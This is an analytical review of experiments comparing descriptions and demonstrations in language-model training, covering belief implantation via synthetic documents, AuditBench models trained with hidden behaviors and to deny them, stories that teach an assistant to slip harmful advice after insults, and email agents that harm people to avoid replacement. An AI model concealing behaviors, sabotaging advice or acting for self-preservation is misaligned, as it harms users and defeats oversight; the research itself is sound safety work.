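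That verdict depends on measuring the description's worth in demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the partial description reduces squared error from 50 to 20, or by 60%. After 100 demonstrations, it reduces the error from about 0.053 to 0.036, or by about a third, according to the approximate error formula. An experimenter who subtracts errors would therefore call the same mixture subadditive. The description's worth in demonstrations still rises, because after the first 100, each further demonstration removes hardly any error.

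Information theorists define substitutes and complements more strictly. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two signals are substitutes if each adds less to the accuracy of an estimate when the other is already known, and complements if each adds more. If Alice and Bob both receive the same bit, the two copies are substitutes, because Bob's adds nothing to Alice's. Two random bits are complements when the question is whether they differ, since either bit alone is useless but both together give the answer.

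Descriptions and demonstrations can be complements in this stricter sense. Suppose a document states that the assistant uses one system of units for everything, without naming the system, and a demonstration gives the length of a marathon in kilometres. Neither alone establishes whether the assistant will give an oven temperature in Celsius, but together they do. For questions about distances, the demonstration is enough and the document adds nothing. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs a pair of signals with both kinds of content and shows that they count as substitutes or complements depending on which part of the answer earns more points. The same training on a mixture of descriptions and demonstrations can therefore look superadditive on one test but not on another.

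In a message-sorting task by Nguyen and colleagues, a rule sends a message to folder A if two of its six properties have the required values, such as requesting a payment and not concerning travel. A broad note that names one of the two properties narrows the 60 possible rules to 20. By itself, the note is worth nothing to an ideal reader, because a quarter of the 20 rules send any given message to folder A, the same share as of all 60. It is worth 1.4 demonstrations after the reader has seen two sorted messages and 1.8 after four. A specific note that leaves only two rules is worth 3.7 demonstrations by itself, 11.4 after two sorted messages and 14.8 after four. These results support the prediction outside regression, although the task is small and artificial.

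Language models match the ideal reader mainly when they reason before answering. In the task of estimating a mean, a very specific description was worth 34.6 demonstrations to the ideal reader. It was worth less than a third of that to every model without reasoning, but four of the six models tested with reasoning predicted almost as well as the ideal reader. When the prompt gave the description a 10% chance of being wrong, it was worth only 5.0 demonstrations to the ideal reader. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but the description was worth only about 1 demonstration to them without it.

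### Why a thousand paraphrases are not a thousand descriptions

The theory concerns one description in a prompt, but an experimenter who trains on descriptions usually has thousands of documents, all written from the same claim. For an ideal reader, a second copy of a claim adds no information. A thousand paraphrases of one person's report are still worth c observations, whereas reports from a thousand people who each measured the mean independently, with the precision of the description above, would together be worth 1,000c. The random choices a language model makes when writing the paraphrases don't add information about the mean either. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that randomness in a pipeline adds information about a source only if it is connected to something that depends on the source.

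A new demonstration, by contrast, usually has a new input and can rule out possibilities that earlier ones left open. Demonstrations can also stop adding information. In the message-sorting task, the ideal reader's average squared error is below 0.0005 after 32 sorted messages, so further messages could teach it almost nothing. For a narrow behavior such as producing one fixed string, a few demonstrations might be enough for an ideal reader.

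Paraphrases of a claim may also carry some new information. A support-forum thread written by a language model might specify whether the metric assistant converts cups of flour into grams, which the original claim may have left open. Such details make the description more complete if they agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues had a model revise a set of poor synthetic documents. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context and more direct about its content strengthened the implanted belief considerably, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

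The number of documents matters far more in training than it would for an ideal reader. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a single false claim. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents and continued to grow on harder tests. An ideal reader would have understood the claim from the first few documents, so the additional ones mostly increased uptake, the share of the available information that training builds into the model's behavior.

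Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. For the more plausible claims, a much smaller set of documents, repeated many times, worked about as well as the full set. For one implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. So the effect of a large corpus comes partly from more training on the same claim and partly from variety.

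Training on varied examples helps a model use a claim as well as recite it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to small Qwen3 models. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A test question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After training on one repeated sentence, the models' answers contained the fact more often than they drew the right conclusion from it, by 26 to 28 percentage points. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Repeating the sentence more did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. But 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though they contained no worked applications that would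 have supplied the conclusions the test asked for.

The amount of variety needed differs greatly between experiments. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), the gain from paraphrasing each fact began to level off at about three paraphrases. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating a text helped for about 20 exposures and then did harm, while paraphrases continued to help up to about 40. The advantage of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and for some questions it nearly disappeared when each training step included more general text. Uptake therefore depends on the model and the training settings as well as the documents. The claims that Slocum and colleagues used in training mostly contradicted what the model had already learned, which may be one reason they needed thousands of documents.

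*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used GPT-4 to expand 1.3 million tokens of articles and books into 455 million tokens of text about how the people, places and ideas in them relate. Training Llama 3 8B on this text raised its accuracy on questions about the originals from 39.5% to 56.2%, while training on the originals lowered accuracy. Training on plain rephrasings improved accuracy more slowly than training on the text about relations.

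Their mathematical model of this result treats knowledge as links between pairs of things. If the source links A to B and B to C, a rewritten text can link A to C directly, and the language model then memorizes that link in training. Accuracy rises with more rewriting, then levels off once the language model has learned every link that follows from the source. This suggests that training on more versions of a description helps only until the model has learned everything the description implies about the behavior. Demonstrations could improve accuracy further if they show something the description leaves out.

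Standard information theory has no term for this kind of gain, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structure that a reader with limited computing power can extract from data. Transforming data with a fixed procedure can increase this measure without adding information in the ordinary sense. The measure supports the distinction between information and uptake, but it does not predict how many documents it takes to teach a behavior. Finzi and colleagues also note that extracting more structure does not guarantee better performance on a particular task.

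At low doses, the exchange rate (the number of descriptions per demonstration) therefore depends largely on how quickly the model absorbs the claim, which better writing or more passes over the same documents could change. At high doses, it depends more on what the claim leaves unspecified.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory treats a description's reliability as a known probability, but a model has to learn it from the training data, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on prompts in which one description in ten was irrelevant. The networks gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every description in the test was relevant, so they had learned how much to rely on descriptions in general. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports something similar for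 statements in fine-tuning data. One tag marked definitions that were consistent with the question-and-answer pairs in the same data, and another marked false definitions. The model later absorbed new definitions more readily when they carried the tag for consistent ones.

Other experiments found no such effect. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removed them, belief in the claim hardly changed. The true statements that Meinke and Evans added as evidence of reliability didn't strengthen their other descriptions. A famous name is only a sign of credibility, whereas the tags had a record that the model could learn from. This difference might explain the first result but not the second, because Meinke and Evans supplied a record too. So it is uncertain whether demonstrations that agree with a set of documents would make a model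 trust the documents' other claims, as an ideal reader would.

Order also doesn't matter in the theory, because an ideal reader reaches the same conclusion whether the description comes before or after the demonstrations. But when a model is trained, later training can undo the effect of earlier training. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts as repeated sentences, the model could answer only 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact. When they used varied examples for the later facts, it could answer 44% to 48%. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference.

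In a related run of twenty facts, the model often failed every question about an earlier fact while still giving the original sentence a much higher probability than before training. Some of the information remained but no longer affected the answers. Developers usually train on documents first and conversations later, as in midtraining followed by fine-tuning. In that order, the conversations could suppress the description's effect, and a mixture would then fall short of the theory's prediction even if the two kinds of data contain complementary information.

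## Experiments that replace demonstrations with descriptions

The most direct way to compare descriptions with demonstrations is to train one copy of a model on each, then give both copies the same test. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, usually while investigating something else, and at face value their results differ widely. In one experiment, a single description matched 100 demonstrations. In another, 1,000 demonstrations taught a behavior that the model never showed after training on 1,000 descriptions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had already learned and in whom or what the descriptions were about.

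### One program against a hundred worked examples

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by reading its definition in training. Their descriptions were short Python programs with invented names. One, Blaankle, adds a number to itself and returns the absolute value, so it returns 6 for −3. The demonstrations were word problems that gave an input and its output, with or without the intermediate steps. In the test, the model received an input and a pointer to the program, such as its name, but not the program itself. Before training, every model scored zero, because the programs were random combinations of loops, conditions and arithmetic that no model could have seen before.

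The two kinds of data have different losses. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, here a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct text:

declarative loss = −log p(s | c)

execution loss = −log p(y | c, x)

Here, s is the text of the program, c is the context that points to it, x is an input and y is the worked answer. Reducing the declarative loss makes the model better at reciting the program, but that loss does not reward running it. When Cook and colleagues trained models only on the programs used for testing, the models gained little or no ability to run them.

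Their solution was to use other programs to teach the model how reciting code relates to running it. They used 100 training functions, each with its code and 30 worked examples, and 100 test functions, for which the model saw only the code. In the "proactive" curriculum, stage 1 mixed the code and worked examples of the training functions, and stage 2 added the code of the test functions. After stage 1, a change to the model that makes a new program easier to recite should also make it easier to run. The "retroactive" curriculum started with the code of all 200 functions and then added the worked examples of the training functions. Every stage lasted five passes through the data. The request before each program was phrased in one of 20 ways, and this variety turned out to be essential.

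After the proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, solved 37% of the problems on the test functions. Models were more reliable when the prompt included the program.

For comparison, models that had completed stage 1 were trained on worked examples of the test functions instead of the code. Training on one program matched or beat training on up to 100 worked examples, whether the examples included intermediate steps or only inputs and outputs. One description therefore equals about 100 demonstrations, at a modest level of accuracy. The description's advantage may be even larger in tokens, since a word problem with its reasoning can easily be longer than a program of a few lines.

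### The price of the first stage

The figure of 100 excludes the 3,000 worked examples in stage 1 (30 for each of 100 functions). Both sides of the comparison received those examples, so the comparison is a fair test of what to do next with a model that has already had stage 1 training. The figure does not show how much data it would take to teach a behavior to a model without that training.

Suppose 100 demonstrations would teach a function even without stage 1. Teaching one new function by description would then take 3,000 demonstrations of other functions and one program, while teaching it directly would take 100 demonstrations. The two methods would need the same number of demonstrations for 30 new functions. For 100 new functions, descriptions would save 7,000 of 10,000 demonstrations. The true break-even point is probably below 30 functions, because stage 1 also gives practice in solving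 such problems, and a model without it might need more than 100 demonstrations per function. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this earlier training, calling it sample-efficient "given an initial meta-train phase".

Without that phase, the same program was worth almost nothing, so its value depended on the model's earlier training at least as much as on the program. In further experiments with Llama models, accuracy on functions seen only as code rose with the number of other functions that came with worked examples and the number of examples for each. Accuracy also rose with model size. A model with 8 billion parameters and 100 functions with worked examples did about as well as one with 1 billion parameters and 800 such functions.

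Repeating the test programs can partly replace the first stage. When the experimenters mixed all the data together, Llama 3.1 8B approached the accuracy of the two-stage curriculum as they added more copies of the test programs, with varied text around them. They suspect that the early copies are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to answers. If this also happens with documents about an assistant's behavior, then a count of the documents needed to teach the behavior includes many that the model saw too early to learn from.

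The retroactive order, the usual one in practice, worked less well. When stage 2 trained the model to imitate worked examples, the model first memorized them and only later improved on the test functions. Reinforcement learning on the same problems generalized faster. On real exercises from the programming website LeetCode, the retroactive curriculum did about as well as training on the worked examples alone, so having read the test programs earlier made little difference. The proactive curriculum still did best there.

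### What code specifies and English leaves open

A program fixes the output for every input, so demonstrations add nothing for an ideal reader who already has it. By contrast, 100 demonstrations might never include a case that triggers a condition for large negative numbers only. A program could therefore be worth more than any number of examples to an ideal reader, and the measured value of 100 reflects uptake in training more than how much information the program contains. A statement that an assistant flatters its users leaves much more unspecified, such as how often it does so and whether it flatters people who ask it to stop. The rate for programs is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate for descriptions of flattery.

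Even when a description is complete, its wording affects how much a model learns from it. Cook and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the programs into English, so that Blaankle became a process that doubles its input and returns the absolute value. The models learned less from the English than from the code, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that code may have worked better because ordinary language is ambiguous and long, or because the models have had more practice reasoning from code. They give the rate of 100 only for code.

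They also taught the models artificial grammars, sets of rules for word order and sentence structure. The models saw example sentences for 100 grammars and only the rules for 100 others. After either stage of the proactive curriculum alone, the models' sentences followed the rules of the second group about as often as random strings of words did. After both stages, they followed them much more often. So the method works outside programming, but these rules are again a complete formal specification.

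A test with ciphers shows what demonstrations can leave out. Some ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and on the web a shift of 13 is much more common than most others. Cook and colleagues invented three variants of standard ciphers and made worked examples with a similar imbalance. They first trained GPT-4o on code and worked examples for 500 LeetCode problems, then on the cipher code, the skewed examples or both.

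The model trained on skewed examples did worse when the shift changed, while the one trained on code was much less sensitive to it. The mixture gave the best results. This fits the theory of partial descriptions with the roles reversed, since the examples cover only part of the task and the description fills in the rest. Two useful datasets together should beat either one even if they don't interact, so the mixture's better results aren't evidence that it was superadditive.

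Examples can also help a model follow a rule that it would otherwise ignore. In *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2023), one task was a new arithmetic operation that adds two numbers and then adds 1. A model with only the rule in its prompt tended to give the ordinary sum, so the experimenters added three examples. Three examples without the rule were not enough either.

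### Compassion toward animals

No program lists the right answers for a value such as compassion. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on animal-friendly data, using either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The documents included policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. Many contained the claim that AI assistants that have learned to be helpful and avoid harm develop empathy for other species on their own. In the pairs, a user asked about an animal and the assistant gave a compassionate answer.

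The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another language model judges each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, for example whether it offers alternatives that cause less harm. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the model trained on pairs scored 40.4%.

The two training sets had about the same number of items but different amounts of text. The model trained on pairs learned only from the assistant's answers, which averaged 74 tokens and totaled about 0.19 million. The other model learned from every token of its documents, 5.12 million in all, or about 27 times as many. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report this difference and say that their result compares whole training procedures, not data formats alone.

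The exact ratio is uncertain. The larger figure is exactly 2,500 times 2,048, and 2,048 is a common limit on the length of a training text, so the figure may be a maximum rather than an actual count. In their analysis of the data's diversity, Brazilek and Tidmarsh report 3 million tokens of documents and 188,000 tokens of answers, a ratio of 16 to 1.

With either ratio, the result shows only that a long document moved the score more than a short answer did. Matching the documents' 5.12 million tokens would take about 69,000 answers, while matching the answers' 0.19 million would take only 93 documents of 2,048 tokens. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 shorter documents before a model believed a false claim, so 93 might have had little effect on compassion. With equal numbers of tokens, the answers could have moved the score more than the documents did.

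The final scores don't show which format raised the score more per token, because that depends on the model's score before training. If the score rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the documents, which had 27 times as many tokens, were more efficient only if they raised the score more than 27 times as much as the answers did. That requires a starting score above 39.0%, since (76.8 − 39.0) / (40.4 − 39.0) = 27. From any lower starting score, the answers were more efficient. Even then, they might not remain more efficient at larger doses, because diminishing returns would favor the smaller dataset.

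The model's starting score may well have been above 39%. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the same chat model on documents about urban density and then on 5,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. It scored 44.8% without any animal data. The pairs about animals may therefore have taught the model little, or even lowered its score. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also continued training both models on ordinary instructions, with nothing about animals, and the results suggest the same thing.

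| Ordinary examples added | Score after animal documents | Score after animal question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on pairs gained 11 points from data that had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the cause is a difference in structure between the two sets of questions and answers. One possible difference is length. A judge who looks for evidence, alternatives and trade-offs will find fewer in a 74-token reply, and the ordinary data may have taught the model to write longer replies. If so, part of the original 36-point difference came from the style of the answers rather than from compassion. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

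Brazilek and Tidmarsh did rule out leading questions as an explanation for the documents' advantage. Many of their training questions were leading, such as one that asked whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer brutal treatment. When they rewrote the questions in neutral language and kept the answers, the documents still had a 7-point advantage. This test did not control for the difference in tokens, or for a difference in content, since the documents made claims about what AI assistants are like.

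That content seems to matter. In a separate experiment, documents that attributed compassion to AI systems raised the score more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The choice of model to write the documents also mattered. When three commercial models each wrote 1,000 documents from the same template, training on the three sets gave scores of 46.7%, 38.4% and 37.3%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh caution that some comparisons, including this one, used a single training run per condition. Still, a 9-point difference with the same number of documents suggests that any exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations holds only for documents of a particular quality.

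*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a result in the other direction. Conversations in which a speaker stated liberal or conservative beliefs changed a model's behavior on a later task that tested for gender bias. Synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis changed only the model's answers to closely related questions. But the conversations and documents covered different topics, so the difference in results may not be due to format.

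### The same facts at the same length

A fairer comparison would give both formats the same content and the same amount of text. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) did this for factual knowledge in *From Style to Facts*. They trained the commercial models Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash on facts about real and fictional people, species and companies. Each fact received about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format, so a set of 20 facts about one subject had about 200,000 characters, or some 50,000 tokens.

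Both models learned the facts better from question-and-answer pairs than from encyclopedia articles, even when the test was to fill in a missing sentence in an encyclopedia article, a task that the articles matched more closely. This held for numbers as well as for other kinds of facts. The main exception was a test in which the model had to use a fact while reasoning about something else. Worked examples of such reasoning did best on that test, but accuracy was fairly low with every format.

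Texts with the same number of characters can still differ in how directly they state each fact. In one printed exchange, the question is how many authors a fictional writer has named as influences, and the answer is ten. The exchange takes about 140 characters, so an allotment of 10,000 fits about 70 of that length. Each paragraph of the articles contains many facts. Zhao and colleagues controlled the amount of information in each format and say that no simple argument from information theory explains the gap. They suggest that models have trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long text.

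It is uncertain how much of this carries over to behaviors. The article and a question-and-answer pair about a writer's influences both describe facts, but the pair also demonstrates answering a question about them, which is the skill that most of the tests require. Zhao and colleagues used only role-played conversations to teach a model facts about a persona it should adopt, so they have no comparison with documents for that case.

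The doses also differ greatly from those in the animal experiment. Zhao and colleagues used tens of thousands of tokens per dataset and expect different trends at the scale of continued pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents contained about a hundred times as many tokens in total. Question-and-answer pairs might work better at small doses and documents at large ones, in which case the exchange rate would be one at the dose where their curves cross. The two experiments are consistent with this, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it.

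Zhao and colleagues also explain why demonstrations are considered efficient. In a preliminary experiment, 500 to 700 short conversations were enough to teach a model a tone of voice, and a judge matched 96.3% of answers to the correct tone out of ten. A model trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about recent events answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. But a tone contains very little information, about 5 bits by their estimate, whereas the articles contain hundreds of separate facts. A few hundred demonstrations may be far more than a model needs to learn a simple habit. If so, dividing a number of documents by that number of demonstrations would give a misleading exchange rate between the two.

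### Fourteen hidden behaviors by two routes

The same problem affects AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have the same hidden behaviors using either 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents. Of these experiments, it is the most relevant to data poisoning, because it uses behaviors a developer would not want, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

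Both routes used the same training settings, with one pass through the data in batches of eight. The documents produced 5,000 updates to the model, while the demonstrations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, produced 750. Fewer than 3,000 demonstrations actually showed the behavior, because some used borderline scenarios in which it should not appear, to teach the model where the behavior stops.

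Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of a behavior by testing each finished model in 50 scenarios designed to bring that behavior out. A classifier scored how clearly the behavior appeared on a ten-point scale, and the strength was the share of scenarios that scored at least 5. They plot these shares for each model and conclude that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the untrained Llama 3.3 70B did. Both doses were therefore large enough to have an effect, though the effects may not have been equal.

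An invented example shows how far the ratio of doses can be from the exchange rate at a given effect. On the Hill curves from the earlier example, where 4,000 descriptions or 200 demonstrations give half of the maximum effect, 40,000 descriptions produce the behavior in 91% of answers and 3,000 demonstrations produce it in 99.6%. Both methods would look successful, and the ratio of doses is about 13 descriptions per demonstration. But 632 demonstrations would have been enough to reach 91%, so the exchange rate at that effect is 63 descriptions per demonstration. With only one dose of each kind, an experimenter cannot tell whether a curve is still rising or has leveled off. A strength measured on 50 scenarios is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 points at 91%.

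Even if the plot gave exact strengths, they would not show how documents alone compare with demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strengths after a further round of training that taught the models not to admit their behavior. For every model, this round included 1,000 of the demonstrations to keep the behavior from fading. The documents had induced the behavior before this round, but the plotted strengths for the "document" models reflect training on both 40,000 documents and 1,000 demonstrations.

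The two routes also left the models with different kinds of knowledge. Before the further training, all the document models often confessed their behavior when questioned, but most of the models trained on demonstrations did not do so reliably. The document models remained more likely to confess afterwards and were also easier to investigate. An automated auditor with a tool for drawing many free-running text samples from the model identified the hidden behavior in 83% to 87% of its attempts on document models. The same tool brought only modest gains on models trained on demonstrations. This makes sense because the documents describe the behavior and teach the model to produce more such text. Amounts of the two kinds of data that have equal effects on a model's behavior can therefore have very different effects on what it discloses.

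### Whom the documents describe

A system prompt told the AuditBench models that they were PRISM-4, the fictional assistant described in their training documents. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such documents without that link between model and character. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. Each set of documents contained 440,000 to 480,000 words (roughly 600,000 tokens), and they mixed it with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

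After training on the documents, Qwen3.5-9B and another open model showed the characters' behaviors in none or almost none of their answers. A thousand question-and-answer pairs that demonstrated one of the behaviors were enough to teach it. In models already trained on the documents, 1,000 pairs were also enough for six similar behaviors, such as a preference for cats, to appear in every test answer.

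Taken literally, this means no exchange rate exists at this dose, because 1,000 documents did not match even a small number of demonstrations. But the documents never claimed that the model itself behaves like Ducky. For two of the three characters, the instructions for writing the documents specified that general AI assistants lack the trait. A model that believed those documents would have no reason to change its own answers.

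The models did learn about the characters. When a system prompt told Qwen3.5-9B to show one of a character's two behaviors, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. The same prompts had no such effect on a model not trained on the documents. In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, a document about Ducky has almost no reliability as a description of the assistant until something, in this case the prompt, suggests that the assistant is like Ducky.

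Similarity to the subject can have the same effect without any prompt. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with short stories whose characters are all human. In some stories, a helpful character gives good advice but, after being insulted, starts slipping harmful suggestions into it. The experimenters trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 followed this pattern. Another model then held ordinary conversations with the trained model about medicine, cooking, home safety and similar topics, and insulted it partway through.

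Without any sabotage stories in its training data, the assistant gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations when the user insulted it. With 100 stories, the rate was 16%, and it rose further with 2,000. The model trained on 100 stories never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. The stories fall between descriptions and demonstrations. They show the behavior in detail, but a human character carries it out, and the assistant only tells the story at a user's request. The experiment did not include ordinary chat demonstrations for comparison, so it shows the effect of three amounts of story data but not how many stories equal one demonstration.

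The amount of text was still small. At 500 to 1,000 words each, 100 stories contain at most 100,000 words, less than a quarter of what Hahm and colleagues used for one character. About one in six of their documents was also a novel excerpt featuring the character, so the use of fiction doesn't explain the difference. The models, behaviors and training formats differed too, but *Story Imprinting* includes a more controlled test of the subject's influence. Its training data combined stories about helpful characters, who started talking about bees when told not to do something, with stories about dismissive characters, who started talking about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit more often, except when a system prompt made it unhelpful and dismissive, which led it to show the dismissive characters' habit more often instead.

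## Experiments that add descriptions to demonstrations

In 2026, several groups trained models on both descriptions and demonstrations, usually hoping that documents about good conduct would help ordinary safety training carry over to new situations. Their results range from nearly eliminating a dangerous behavior to having no detectable effect. Most of the groups wanted to remove a behavior, so a lower rate of that behavior usually means the training worked better.

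### Cheese preferences with two explanations

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with demonstrations whose intended lesson is ambiguous. In their fine-tuning conversations, the assistant expresses preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these to prefer affordable things in general, American things in general, or just cream cheese.

The experimenters wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. One version explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet learned to hold conversations, and trained each on synthetic documents discussing a different version. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

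The copies differed on other subjects. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that received the documents and ordinary instruction data, but no cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly. One possible reason is that the model learned the value from the documents, while the cheese conversations gave it evidence that the documents were about itself.

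A combination that beats documents alone is not necessarily superadditive, since the gain might equal what the demonstrations achieve by themselves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the released materials allowed, and calculated an interaction:

T(both) − T(demonstrations alone) − T(documents alone) + T(neither)

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value in the test. The result is positive when the gain from the combination exceeds the sum of the two separate gains, so this is the rule that adds percentage points.

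| Model | Interaction for affordability (points) | Interaction for America (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Granite | 8.4 | 6.2 |

Six of the twelve interactions are clearly above zero, one (Gemma's for America) is barely above zero, and five are indistinguishable from zero. The average is about 6 points. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* calls the effects "small and inconsistent", which seems right. Llama had the largest interaction for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had the largest for affordability and none for America. If documents generally changed what the cheese conversations taught, a model that showed the effect for one value would probably show it for the other. Each condition had only one training run, so the published intervals omit variation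 between runs and understate the uncertainty.

The interaction can also be positive when the combination doesn't produce the strongest value. In OLMo, the America documents led to more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. Since the interaction was still 9.2 points, the cheese conversations must have lowered the score by more than 9.2 points in the model without documents. The documents reduced that loss, which the formula counts as superadditive, but a developer who wanted pro-American answers would have done better to leave the demonstrations out.

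### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested "agentic misalignment", a behavior with more serious consequences. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

For this experiment, the Model Spec covered self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The demonstrations were nearly 10,000 conversations, each with one question and one answer that followed the spec. None involved email or tools, so good behavior in the test had to come from generalization.

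Training on documents and demonstrations together reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations alone reduced it only to 48% and 14%, even though they included written reasoning about the spec before each answer. Combining documents with demonstrations that lacked this reasoning still produced lower rates on both models than using demonstrations with reasoning alone, so the documents could substitute for the reasoning.

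The text of Li and colleagues' announcement gives no rate for documents alone, but says that neither part alone comes close to the combination. One can still apply the interaction rules in reverse, by working out what the missing rate would have to be for the combination to count as superadditive.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-32B: superadditive if documents alone leave more than | Qwen3-32B: superadditive if documents alone leave more than |
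|---|---|---|
| Bliss's rule | 7% | 27% |
| Adding log-odds | 11% | 35% |
| Adding percentage points | 25% | 47% |

On Qwen2.5, demonstrations alone left 48/68 of the original misbehavior. If documents alone left a rate of D, Bliss's rule predicts D × 48/68 for the combination, which equals the observed 5% when D is about 7%. Documents that achieved 7% alone would have come very close to the combination, so Li and colleagues' statement implies that the result is superadditive by Bliss's rule. It is probably superadditive in log-odds too. In percentage points, it is superadditive only if documents alone left more than a quarter of the tests ending in harm.

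The case for superadditivity is much weaker for Qwen3, where demonstrations alone reached 14%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured the released models again and found an even smaller gap between demonstrations alone (14%) and the combination (11%), from a starting rate of 51%. For the combination to be superadditive on these figures, the rate after training on documents alone would have to be at least 39% by Bliss's rule, or 48% by adding percentage points. If documents alone worked reasonably well, the combination would therefore be subadditive by every rule. For Qwen2.5, the new measurements agree with the original ones, at 48% for demonstrations alone and 3% for the combination.

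### How many demonstrations the documents replaced

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, with and without 41 million tokens of documents. Models trained with the documents misbehaved less at every number of demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a comparable rate of misbehavior. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did.

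A ratio like this can be converted into an equivalent dose once we know the number of demonstrations at which it holds. Suppose 1,250 demonstrations with documents match 75,000 without them, a factor of 60. The documents then replaced 73,750 demonstrations, using about 560 document tokens for each one replaced. If the factor held at 100 demonstrations instead, the same documents would have replaced only 5,900.

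Li and colleagues say only that the savings are largest when demonstrations are few. The largest number of demonstrations they tested, 80,000, is 64 times the smallest, 1,250, so a 60-fold saving fits within that range only if the smaller number is between 1,250 and about 1,330.

| Factor | Demonstrations used with documents | Demonstrations replaced | Document tokens per demonstration replaced |
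|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (Qwen3, no reasoning) | 1,250 to 1,330 | 73,750 to 78,700 | 520 to 560 |
| 40 (Qwen2.5) | 1,250 to 2,000 | 48,750 to 78,000 | 530 to 840 |
| 10 (Qwen3, with reasoning) | 1,250 to 8,000 | 11,250 to 72,000 | 570 to 3,600 |

These figures rest on the assumption that Li and colleagues did not extrapolate beyond the doses they tested. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the factor of 60 would mean that roughly half a document replaced each demonstration.

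Adding the documents reduced the number of demonstrations needed 60-fold, but it did not reduce the total training data by that much, because the documents are training data too. If a demonstration averaged 500 tokens, the two methods would need about the same amount of text: 37.5 million tokens for 75,000 demonstrations, and 41.6 million for 1,250 demonstrations plus the documents. The documents might still be the better choice for a developer who can generate them cheaply or who has few good demonstrations.

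The ratios are also less precise than they look. They come from one training run per condition, and wherever a curve is nearly flat, they are as uncertain as Yu and Mooney's estimate for the robot arm. At high doses of demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without documents, so the test could not measure what the documents add at those doses.

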